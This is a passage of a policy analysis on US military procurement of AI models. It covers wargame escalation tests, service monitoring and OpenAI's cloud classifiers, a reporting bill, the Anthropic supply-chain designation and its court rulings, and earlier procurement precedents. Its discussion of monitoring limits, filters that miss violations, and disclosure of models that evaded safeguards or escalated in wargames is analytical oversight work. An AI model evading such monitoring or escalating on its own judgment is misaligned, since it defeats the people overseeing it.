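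These experiments do not show that a deployed model would start a war. The researchers gave the models decisions that the Pentagon says people will make. The models had no staff or allies to consult and may have had no reason to treat the crisis as more than a game. Fiction and military theory also contain many examples of escalation that they could imitate. The tests used commercial versions of the models, and newer models have since replaced all of them.

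A model's rate of escalation also means little without a human rate to compare it with. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the responses of 214 national security experts and language models to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models broadly agreed on strategy but differed on many specific actions. Neither group is a standard of correct behaviour, so the comparison shows where a model differs from what experts tend to do, but not whether the difference is a mistake.

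The experiments are most useful as designs for acceptance tests. A buyer could run every planning case with and without a deadline, in five wordings, and with the countries swapped, and require the main recommendation to stay the same in at least 90% of pairs of runs. The buyer would not need to decide which recommendation is right, and software could do most of the marking.

### Who can watch the model in service

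Anthropic knows Claude better than anyone but cannot read the department's prompts or Claude Gov's risk scores. The department or its contractors can presumably read the scores, but it is unclear whether anyone reviews them.

Most of the monitoring therefore falls to the department. The simplest method is to have officers review a random sample of the model's work. If they check 300 answers a week and the failure rate has risen to 1%, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure in the first week. If it has risen to only 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 26%, and they may need ten weeks to reach the same confidence. Sampling usually finds common failures quickly, but to find rare ones the department needs another source, such as investigations after strikes.

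The reviewers also have to look for changes in the tasks, the data and the users, because the model's weights stay fixed and a rising failure rate usually means that one of these has changed. If a tool was tested only on buildings and officers begin to use it on moving vehicles, the old results no longer apply. Reviewers who read a record of users' requests will see that change before it causes a failure. A contract can require the integrator to keep such records, but it cannot make the department assign someone to read them.

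### OpenAI's cloud arrangement

OpenAI has kept more visibility for itself. Its agreement for classified work covers only models that run in the cloud, behind filters that the company operates. Each user request goes through OpenAI's software on the server, where classifiers can score and block either the request or the answer. The company can update these classifiers without retraining the model. It also promises security-cleared engineers to help the government, and cleared safety researchers "in the loop".

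This arrangement can detect some violations, which is more than Anthropic could do, but it cannot verify that there are none. OpenAI therefore overstates its value in saying it will let the company "independently verify" that the department has not crossed its red lines. The classifiers process text, and if they keep records they might detect a script requesting thousands of profiles. They cannot determine whether a court order exists or what an officer does with an answer after copying it into another system. Like other filters, they will also miss some violations and flag some permitted uses.

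The role of the cleared staff is hard to assess because OpenAI has not explained whether they read live requests, see summaries or are only available when someone calls. According to Tillipman, Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions", and said that the Pentagon wanted the company's technical expertise but not its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. A researcher could therefore probably report that the model was misreading images, but would have less standing to object to the purpose of the work. Secrecy law would also prevent a cleared employee from telling the public about a breach, so outsiders would have to rely on the company to act against a large customer.

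Tillipman nonetheless thinks the technical controls may be the most meaningful protection in the agreement, because they can stop a forbidden use as it happens. That seems right for uses that are obvious from the text. The controls also make the department's position look odd. Michael justified excluding Anthropic partly by citing the risk that it could disable Claude during an operation, though Anthropic had no means of doing so. By OpenAI's account, the department then accepted a supplier that controls the filters every request must pass through, which on paper gives OpenAI more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had.

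The tests described above are of little use if OpenAI can change its classifiers the next day. A contract could give the department some protection by requiring OpenAI to give notice before it changes a classifier, except to fix an urgent fault, and by requiring the whole service to be retested afterwards. The department has planned a working group of AI developers, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff, which would be a good place to agree on a common procedure.

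### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

A developer that sees nothing on classified networks still learns a great deal from its commercial customers. If thousands of people find a new way around a model's safeguards, the developer usually hears of it long before the Pentagon. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Gillibrand, a Democrat, want suppliers to pass on that knowledge. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Vincent described in October 2026, would give the defence secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more.

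| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Certify that the information given to the department is still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |
| Report a national security incident, such as theft of a model's weights | Within 72 hours of discovering it |
| Report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model | Within seven days of discovering that it is material |

The companies would also have to describe their security measures and disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without instructions. These disclosures would help because a buyer's own tests are least likely to find behaviour that appears once in a million conversations. However, nothing Vincent describes in the bill would require the department to tell the developer, who could fix the problem, if an officer found a dangerous fault on a classified network.

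The deadlines are tight for thefts but loose for routine changes. If the department replaces its models as quickly as Hegseth wants, up to three new ones could enter service between certifications. A duty to certify each new version before delivery would be more useful than a fixed interval. The seven-day deadline is also easier to evade than the 72-hour one, because the countdown starts only when the company concludes that a problem is material. Gillibrand's own June bill has a stricter test, under which the countdown can start when a reasonable person would think the behaviour likely to be material.

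The $100 million threshold would probably cover the largest developers. The prototype agreements of July 2025 had ceilings of $200 million each, but the final rules would have to specify whether a ceiling counts toward the threshold. A developer whose model reaches the military only through an integrator might have no deal of its own to count. The U.S. Senate's text of Gillibrand's June bill avoids this problem by covering any company that develops or provides a designated frontier model under a defence contract of any value. It would require a reporting clause in new contracts from 30 days after enactment and in existing ones within 90 days. The department would then have seven days to notify the two armed services committees of each incident, so Congress would not have to rely on the department to volunteer the information.

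Both proposals use procurement to obtain information, and it is suited to that task. The government only has to make prompt disclosure a condition of payment, without deciding what a model should refuse or which wars it may help to fight. A company can report a fault even if it does not know how to fix it.

Neither bill was in force in early December 2026. House members had worked on similar ideas for the annual defence bill. An amendment published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June proposed voluntary guidance for AI contractors on insider threats, and a subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Banks has also described a reporting duty as part of the defence bill, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026)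 released the bill's negotiated text on 8 December, but both chambers still had to pass it before any reporting duty in it could bind a supplier.

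## Enforcing the terms when buyer and supplier disagree

If the naval base compiled its 200,000 profiles despite a contract that forbade them, the developer could complain, claim money or decline to renew, but it probably could not make the base stop. The department has stronger remedies against a supplier, including the right to end most contracts whenever it likes. In its dispute with Anthropic, it went well beyond those remedies and excluded the company as a supply chain risk. Two federal courts have reached opposite results on whether it could do so.

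### Ordinary remedies

Disputes under most FAR contracts follow the Contract Disputes Act of 1978. The supplier sends a written claim to the contracting officer, who works for the buyer. If the claim is for more than $100,000, the officer has 60 days to decide it or to name a date for the decision. A supplier that loses can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year. Either route commonly takes a year or more.

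The standard disputes clause obliges the supplier to keep working while a dispute is being resolved. If the supplier stops, the department can terminate the contract for cause and charge it for the extra cost of a replacement, unless the supplier later proves that a serious breach by the government excused the stoppage.

The board or court can award money and interpret the contract, but it generally cannot order the department to stop using a product. Money is a poor remedy for forbidden profiling because the developer has suffered little measurable financial loss and the people profiled are not parties to the contract.

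A developer whose model reaches the military through an integrator is in an even weaker position, because it has no contract with the department and so cannot bring a claim under the act in its own name. It has to persuade the integrator to bring one, or sue the integrator, its own customer. Anthropic would have been in this position for much of the military's use of Claude.

Other transaction agreements fall outside the act, so the parties write their own dispute procedure. Typically, they refer a disagreement to more senior officials by fixed deadlines. That can be much faster than a lawsuit, but the final decision-maker often works for the department, and it is less settled which court can hear the case afterwards.

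The government can end an ordinary contract for its own convenience without showing that the supplier did anything wrong. It pays for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not for the profit the supplier expected. The supplier has no matching right unless the parties add one, so it usually has to wait for the contract to expire. A company that objects to a term before bidding can file a protest, but the agency usually has to show only that the requirement reasonably reflects its needs.

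Switching suppliers is the department's most effective remedy because it doesn't require anyone's permission. It works only if a substitute is already cleared for the same network, which is a good reason to keep two models available even when one is clearly better.

### Disputes during an operation

These remedies mostly determine who pays. If a supplier objects the night before a strike, no board will rule in time, so whoever controls the model decides whether it is used. The department can go ahead if it runs the model on its own servers, but the supplier can block the request if its filter is in place. The other side may win its case years later.

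Emergency litigation is faster than an ordinary lawsuit, but still too slow for disputes that arise during a military campaign. Anthropic asked the federal appeals court in Washington on 11 March 2026 to suspend the company's exclusion, and the judges refused on 8 April. At the pace of the Iran campaign, US forces would strike about 9,600 targets in those four weeks. The court issued its final ruling 200 days after Anthropic filed the case.

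A contract could provide something quicker:

> If the supplier reports in writing that a use breaches this contract, an official outside the unit concerned shall decide within three days whether it may continue. The department shall pause the use until then, unless a commander certifies that a pause would endanger lives. If the parties still disagree, either may end the contract on 180 days' notice, and both shall keep to its terms until it ends.

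Three days is too slow for the dawn strike, and the commander's exception would cover it anyway. The clause is better suited to surveillance, which may run for months and does more harm the longer it lasts. The clause's main weakness is that the supplier seldom knows what the department is doing. The department's inspector general could be a good choice for the official, because that office can investigate classified programmes without waiting for a supplier to complain.

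### The break of 27 February

President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately in a Truth Social post at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before Hegseth's 5 p.m. deadline. He gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have stopped a maker of army boots from using Claude to write its advertisements.

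Under Secretary Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, signed a four-page risk assessment on Monday 2 March, one business day after the announcement. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, under two statutes, and Anthropic received notice the next day. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its brief to the appeals court that it did not receive the determination in that case until 19 March. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts.

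Civilian agencies acted even faster. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the nuclear weapons agency issued stop-work orders. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

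On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The Defense Production Act threat

Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. The act lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them ahead of others. It is much less clear that he could use it to make a company sell on terms it offers nobody, or train a new model. The regulations that usually govern such orders let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two prohibitions were among those terms, since it had never sold Claude to the department without them.

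The department chose the designation instead, so no court has ruled on the question. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, thought the two threats contradicted each other because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. They don't quite contradict each other, since a supplier can be dangerous precisely because the department depends on it. But it would make little sense to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the software, and the two laws that Hegseth used are mainly about sabotage.

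### Two definitions of supply chain risk

Congress passed the first law, now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, in 2010 because it worried that the global trade in information technology exposed military networks to attack. The second, section 4713 of title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives similar powers to agencies across the government.

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
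|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| With what aim or effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" it | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" it |
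| What it covers | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Milder measures | The secretary must find in writing that none is reasonably available | The agency head must find the same |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |

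The two definitions share most of their words. The case depended largely on the differences in the first two rows. It is hard to call a company an "adversary" for stating its terms openly, but any company is a "person", and "manipulate" can describe a much milder act than "subvert".

### The California judgment

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything on 27 August. She had already blocked the government's actions with a preliminary injunction in March.

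Her first ground was retaliation. The First Amendment forbids officials from punishing a company for speaking on a public issue. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, and the government then had to show that it would have taken them anyway. The evidence on motive was unusually direct. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk grew when Anthropic became hostile "through the press". But no one had recorded a supply chain concern in the two years that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place.

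The government answered that it would have designated Anthropic for refusing the contract term even if the company had kept quiet. Its own lawyers weakened that argument by writing that the department feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. Judge Lin took this as a concession that the company could not have avoided the designation by signing.

The government has more freedom to react to a contractor's speech than to a citizen's, because it has to manage its own work. Judge Lin held that this freedom did not apply, because a ban on private companies' dealings with one another is regulation, not contract management. She added that the government would have lost even under the more lenient test for contractors' speech.

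Her second ground was due process. The designation damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to compete for contracts, so the government owed it notice and a chance to reply beforehand unless the matter was urgent. A reply could have addressed Michael's main fear, that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, by explaining that the company had no access to deployed models. Judge Lin relied on a ruling from nine days earlier, in which the Washington appeals court found that the government owed Hesai notice before labelling it a "Chinese military company".

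The third ground was the statute. Judge Lin read section 3252 as aimed at "covert acts or hacks", which does not describe a supplier openly arguing about its terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The law requires his letters to Congress to discuss milder measures, and they did not. Department rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that the order for contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic had no statutory basis.

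Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional authority, and she found too little evidence against several agencies. She also said the department may choose any AI supplier it likes. Her judgment removes the punishment but does not give Anthropic a right to sell Claude to the military.

The judge's reading of section 3252 seems right, and would probably survive even if an appeals court viewed the government's motives more generously. The retaliation ruling depends more on the evidence in this case, and a secretary who excluded the same company without posting about it would leave much less of it.

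### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the government won the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in the D.C. Circuit. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The majority held that section 4713 does not require a bad motive. It read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant it, so the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, quotes these words in its commentary *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

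Katsas relied on the facts that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. He also relied on a recent dispute over an overseas military operation, which had left the department unsure whether Claude would work the way it needed.

The first two facts are weaker evidence of uncertainty than they seem, because the two disputed prohibitions existed only in the contract and the refusals at the disease agency came from the commercial model. The third is better evidence, although Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

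The constitutional claims failed too. The majority thought that prompt notice after the exclusion, with a fair chance to contest it, was enough. Anthropic contested it, and the department reaffirmed the designation on 3 June (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). On free speech, the majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

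Henderson concentrated on the statute, which she thought Congress had aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that the majority's reading would treat ordinary bargaining as a security threat. Under that reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if the department finds the restriction unreasonable.

Each side has some support in the text. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010, and it attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. Both choices favour the majority. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts, and readers normally take such a phrase to cover only similar acts. Without that limit, the definition seems to cover every supplier, because every developer controls how its product works. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic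 Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements describe a different kind of threat. Henderson probably has the better argument, though not by as much as the company's supporters suggest.

### What remains of the ban

Both rulings can stand because they concern designations made under different laws. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to hear challenges under section 4713, so Judge Lin had no power over that designation. The appeals judges were not reviewing the designation under section 3252.

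| Government action | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| President's order that all agencies stop using Claude | Judge Lin forbade most of the agencies she was asked to cover from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' commercial ties with Anthropic | Judge Lin set it aside |
| Designation under section 3252 | Judge Lin set it aside |
| Exclusion under section 4713 | In force after the D.C. Circuit upheld it |

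Anthropic can therefore sell to civilian agencies, but it cannot supply the Defense Department directly or as a subcontractor. A defence contractor can still use Claude for work unrelated to the military. Lawyers at the firm Blank Rome nevertheless advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that does both military and other work may find that cheaper than proving that it never used Claude for the military work.

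The two courts' constitutional holdings are harder to reconcile. Looking at much the same events, Judge Lin found punishment for speech, while the D.C. Circuit found an ordinary disagreement over terms. Part of the difference comes from scope, since Judge Lin was also reviewing the president's order and the ban on commercial ties, which went far beyond military purchasing. The courts also described the speech differently. The D.C. Circuit's summary refers to Anthropic's support for AI regulation, while Judge Lin focused on its public criticism of the department's contract demand.

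Anthropic petitioned on 13 October for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. It argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court appears not to have decided on the petition by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the court is willing to step in, but a rehearing is far from certain because full courts turn down nearly all such petitions. Granting a full-court rehearing would normally cancel the September judgment, but the exclusion would stay in force until the full court ruled, unless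 the judges suspended it.

The government appealed Judge Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. That court paused the appeal in April to wait for the D.C. Circuit, according to MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026). The government would normally have had 60 days to appeal her August judgment, but there appears to be no public report that it did. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with her on free speech and the full D.C. Circuit did not, the Supreme Court would have a good reason to hear the dispute.

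### The case for dependable supply

The government's best argument is about operational planning rather than sabotage. Armed forces plan operations around equipment that they expect to work, so a commander needs to know before a mission begins if a supplier disputes the use. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief for the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

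That uncertainty is larger for a language model than for most equipment. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that it "might not work in ways the government wants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The department can test each version, but tests miss rare behaviour, and it will need new versions for years. The department can reasonably prefer a supplier whose aims are closer to its own.

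Ending Anthropic's own contract would also have left Claude inside products such as Maven. Judge Lin pointed to ordinary rules that stop contractors from hiring excluded companies as subcontractors. But the rule she quoted exempts commercially available off-the-shelf items, which could include some AI tools, so the government could not rely on it to keep Claude out of contractors' products.

It is less clear that the department needed this law to close the gap. It could have written into its contracts that no delivered system may depend on a model whose terms forbid a lawful military use. That clause would have reached integrators without calling anyone a security risk. The government's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the department had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). But the department gave itself 180 days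 to remove Claude, and an ordinary termination with a transition period could have taken the same time. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a transition.

The government's later conduct also suggests that it was not very alarmed. Judge Lin cited press reports from April that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had started using Mythos, Anthropic's new model for cybersecurity work.

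### The case against coercion

Industry groups accept that the department can decline to do business with a company that refuses its terms, but they object to what else it can now do to that company. CCIA argues that the D.C. Circuit turned a protection against foreign espionage into a "potentially coercive mechanism" and confused openly stated licence terms with hostile acts.

A buyer can get its terms without winning the argument over them if it can threaten the supplier with losses much larger than the contract. Anthropic's prototype agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the government's actions, if they all took effect, would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone, at least ten times the value of the contract. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and Judge Lin has since removed much of what it covered, but a supplier deciding whether to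 refuse a term has to consider the worst case before any court rules.

The trade associations also predict that the department will suffer. Commercial companies have other customers, and some may stay out of defence if one disagreement can endanger the rest of their business. The evidence for this is thin so far. Eight companies had agreed to put their AI on classified networks within about two months of the designation, though they may have done so either because it didn't worry them or because they were afraid to refuse.

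These groups have an interest in the outcome, since their members want to set their own terms and keep the government's business. Their argument would also protect a supplier with much worse terms, such as one that forbade the use of its model against a country where it had large investments. The department should be able to drop that supplier at once. It is harder to see why the department should also be able to label the company a threat for disclosing the restriction before the sale.

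The department should keep its contracting power separate from its power to exclude suppliers on security grounds. If a supplier's terms do not suit the department, it should end the contract and keep the model out of its systems under a rule that applies to every supplier. It should exclude a supplier on security grounds only if it has some evidence that the supplier might deceive it. This approach would have given the department nearly everything it needed from the break with Anthropic, though it would have taken longer with subcontractors.

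### Insisting on a named prohibition

A developer can still ask for a named prohibition in a military contract, and the department can still agree, as it did for two years with Anthropic. But if the department later wants the term dropped and the developer refuses, under the D.C. Circuit's ruling that refusal can support excluding the developer from all the department's work. The law gives the heads of civilian agencies the same power.

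A brief from the Foundation for American Innovation lists the steps that section 4713 still requires before an exclusion: consultation, notice with a chance to respond, written findings and a report to Congress. One of the findings concerns milder measures, and a supplier can prepare for it by putting a transition plan in the contract, which gives the department an obvious alternative to exclusion. Anthropic had offered a plan by email and lost anyway, but a binding one would be harder to ignore.

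Because the majority relied on the fact that Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, developers may also conclude that it is safer to put restrictions in a contract than to train them into the model. That would be unfortunate, because nobody outside the department can check whether a contractual limit is being followed. Moving the restrictions to a contract might not help developers anyway, since Henderson read the majority's reasoning as covering contractual restrictions as well.

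Whether a supplier is treated as a supply chain risk depends heavily on the department's attitude toward it. OpenAI's filters come closer to "denying" the use of a product than anything Anthropic could do, yet nobody calls OpenAI a supply chain risk. If OpenAI and the department had a dispute, the department could cite the same filters as evidence for excluding OpenAI.

Judge Lin's judgment makes it safer for a company to explain its refusal in the press, at least in the western states. But a company can't rely on officials to state their motives online, and the D.C. Circuit treated the refusal itself as a matter of contract, not speech.

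Congress could remove most of the danger by adding a sentence to the 2018 law to specify that a restriction the supplier discloses before the sale is not, by itself, a supply chain risk. The department could still reject the restriction, buy from a competitor and require its integrators to do the same. A supplier that hid a restriction in the model's training would get no protection, so developers would have a reason to disclose their limits before anyone relies on the model in an operation.

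## What earlier procurement rules achieved, and what other governments and legislatures do instead

The Defense Department has used contracts before to set standards for how its suppliers behave. One set of rules covers private armed guards, and another covers the security of contractors' computers. Neither concerns AI, but both were in force long enough for auditors to find out what happened after the clauses went into the contracts.

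### Armed guards

In September 2007, guards from Blackwater, a security company working for the State Department, killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. Early in 2008 Congress ordered the defence secretary to write rules on how companies select, train and equip guards in combat zones and how those guards behave. Later that year the United States backed the Montreux Document, an international text on governments' duty to ensure, as far as they can, that the security companies they hire respect the law of war.

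The Department of Defense issued an internal instruction in July 2009 and then paid to develop a management standard called PSC.1, published in 2012. PSC.1 sets auditable criteria for how a company hires, screens and trains guards and reports incidents, but it does not cover when a guard may shoot. A DFARS clause has required companies to comply with PSC.1 since January 2015, more than seven years after Nisour Square. The Department of Defense (2016) later accepted an international equivalent, ISO 18788, after a public consultation that drew one respondent.

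The clause also regulates conduct more directly by requiring companies to brief their guards on the rules for using force and to report when a guard fires a weapon or when someone is hurt or killed. The clause's text, *Defense Contractors Performing Private Security Functions Outside the United States* (2023), defines the "full cooperation" expected after an incident to include giving investigators timely access to documents and employees.

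Accredited outside bodies audit and certify the companies. In theory, this is a good model for AI because it has a published standard, independent assessors and a duty to report failures.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Private Security Contractors* (2021) that much of it was not working. The clause required companies to comply with the standard but did not specify how they should prove it. Officials in the responsible Pentagon office expected outside certification, but stated on their website that contracting officers could decide what evidence to accept. The office did not track which of the department's contractors had certificates. Army contracting officials, who managed a guard contract worth about $4 billion, could not tell the auditors whether they required one.

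The department could not reliably count its security guards. The auditors compared the employers of deployed guards with the department's list of certified companies and found that about 12% of the guards worked for companies not on the list. The true share could be higher or lower, because the search missed eight other job titles that may involve guarding.

The director of one certification body, which had certified more than 40 companies, told the auditors that it had nobody at the department to call if an incident put a company's certificate in doubt. The official who used to handle these cases had left without a replacement. Contracting officers' representatives did the day-to-day monitoring, and one of them might oversee five contracts and 263 armed people alongside other duties.

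GAO examined oversight, not whether guards behaved better, so the standard may still have done some good. Companies wrote procedures and paid for audits that they would otherwise have skipped. But the department built most of a system for regulating guards and then neglected the routine work of keeping a list and answering the phone.

### Contractor cybersecurity

The cybersecurity rules cover far more companies. The department relies on about 200,000, many of which hold sensitive but unclassified information on their own networks. A DFARS clause, usually called 7012 after its last four digits, requires those companies to protect the information with controls from a list published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Contractors had until the end of 2017 to put the controls in place, and for years the department mostly accepted their word that they had.

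The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) describes visits to nine contractors from a sample of 26, plus one that inspectors had seen before. All nine had deficiencies in security measures as basic as strong passwords and a second proof of identity at login. If inspectors had chosen the nine randomly, they could have been 95% confident that at least 72% of contractors had some deficiency, but they did not, so that figure is only a rough guide.

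The contracting offices had no process, before or after award, for verifying that contractors met the requirements. They did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information. In one case, classified information sat on a commercial cloud service for almost two years because neither the agency nor the contractor acted promptly.

In September 2020 the department issued an interim rule that required contracting officers to verify compliance. A 2022 audit by the DoD Office of Inspector General found similar problems at another group of contractors, including five that had not used automated controls to restrict removable media such as USB drives. The audit attributed the problems to a similar cause, that contracting officers had not checked compliance. The interim rule applied only to contracts awarded or extended after November 2020, so it may not have had time to work.

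The department's longer-term answer was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), set up in 2020 and revised in 2024. CMMC added hardly any new security controls for most companies, but was meant to make them prove that they had the existing ones. In the first phase, which began on 10 November 2025, companies assessed themselves. From 10 November 2026 many would have needed a certificate from an outside assessor, and the department planned to apply CMMC to all covered contracts two years later, according to Fenwick's *A Contractor’s Primer on New DoD Cybersecurity Certification Requirements*.

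The Pentagon had far too few assessors. About 80,000 contractors needed the middle level of certification, according to ExecutiveGov, but experts cited in Host's *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (2026) said the Pentagon had about 100 outside assessors and needed thousands. A certificate lasts three years, so each assessor would have had to assess roughly 270 companies a year, or more than one every working day. In March, GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) criticised the department for failing to plan for outside factors such as this shortage. Shaw's *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* explains that a 2025 audit concluded the department had authorised assessment organisations without properly confirming that they were eligible.

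On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended the outside certification phase, four months before it was due to start. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributes the decision to "prohibitive compliance costs" and paperwork that was driving innovative companies out of defence work. Troutman's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) cites a government cost estimate of about $593,800 for a small business. Contracting officers had to amend live contracts to remove the outside certification requirement.

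The 7012 duty and self-assessment remain, along with some assessments by government staff. This is similar to the arrangement under which inspectors found deficiencies at all nine contractors. But companies now face more risk if they lie about their compliance, because the inspector general has supported five investigations into contractors' cybersecurity since 2022, according to National Law Review's *DoD IG Report Provides Insight into Common Missteps When Protecting CUI* (2024).

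Over half of the 1,100 responses to the department's request for comments supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). This is weak evidence about whether certification improved security, because the respondents were mostly the companies that would have had to pay for it. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, opposes loosening the standard. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has an interest in the outcome, also defended outside verification.

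Kirsten Davies, the current chief information officer, thinks certification puts too much weight on a company's condition on one day. Her criticism is fair, but a company that nobody inspects is harder to trust. By late October her task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

### What AI models have in common with guards and networks

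Both sets of rules had a requirement for which compliance could be observed, an outside assessor, and suppliers who wanted the work. Military AI partly meets these conditions.

| Condition | Guards | Contractor networks | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable requirement | Training records and incident reports, but seldom conduct itself | Mostly: a control is in place or it isn't | Test scores and product features, but seldom how the military uses the model |
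| Outside assessor | Accredited certifiers | About 100 for some 80,000 companies | Few with the necessary clearances and secret test cases |
| Willing suppliers | Yes, since certification helped them win work | Large companies yes, small ones less so | Willing to sell, but reluctant to guarantee results |
| Time between changes | Years | Months to years | Sometimes weeks |

The shortage of assessors that hurt CMMC should be much less serious for models. If ten developers each released four versions a year, the department would need 40 assessments, compared with nearly 27,000 a year for CMMC. Each model assessment would take far more work, and integrators' finished products would add to the total, but a few well-staffed test centres could plausibly handle the work. But a three-year certificate would be useless, because the developer would have replaced the model several times before it expired.

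PSC.1 suggests the cheaper option of certifying the developer's procedures instead of each model. An auditor could check that a developer keeps test cases out of its training data and tells customers about faults. This would help a buyer that lacks the staff to test every version. But a developer with excellent procedures can still produce a model that overlooks a playground, so certifying the developer could not replace the test on planted signs of civilian use.

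Suppliers' bargaining power is a bigger difference. A guard company that wanted the department's business had to accept the clause, whereas a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere can refuse a term it dislikes, as contractors threatened to do over guarantees of neutrality. The department would probably achieve more by asking for evidence and a share in the testing than by asking for a promise.

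The precedents are least helpful on the question that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon. The department enforces the guard clause and the 7012 clause against its suppliers, whereas a supplier would have to enforce a ban on profiling against the department. The department failed to check its contractors' networks even though its own information was at risk. It seems optimistic to expect more diligence about a limit on its own intelligence work that benefits people outside the department.

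### Britain and Japan put the duty on their own officials

In November 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI that turns the ministry's ethical principles into instructions for staff. As a Joint Service Publication, it binds the ministry's civilians and the armed forces, but suppliers have to follow it only as far as their contracts require.

Under JSP 936, each major defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how it applies the principles. A project team assesses the ethical risks of the system's intended use and updates the assessment over the system's life. Riskier projects need more senior approval. The team must also address safety, security, testing and the division of work between people and machines, and get the evidence for all this from the supplier.

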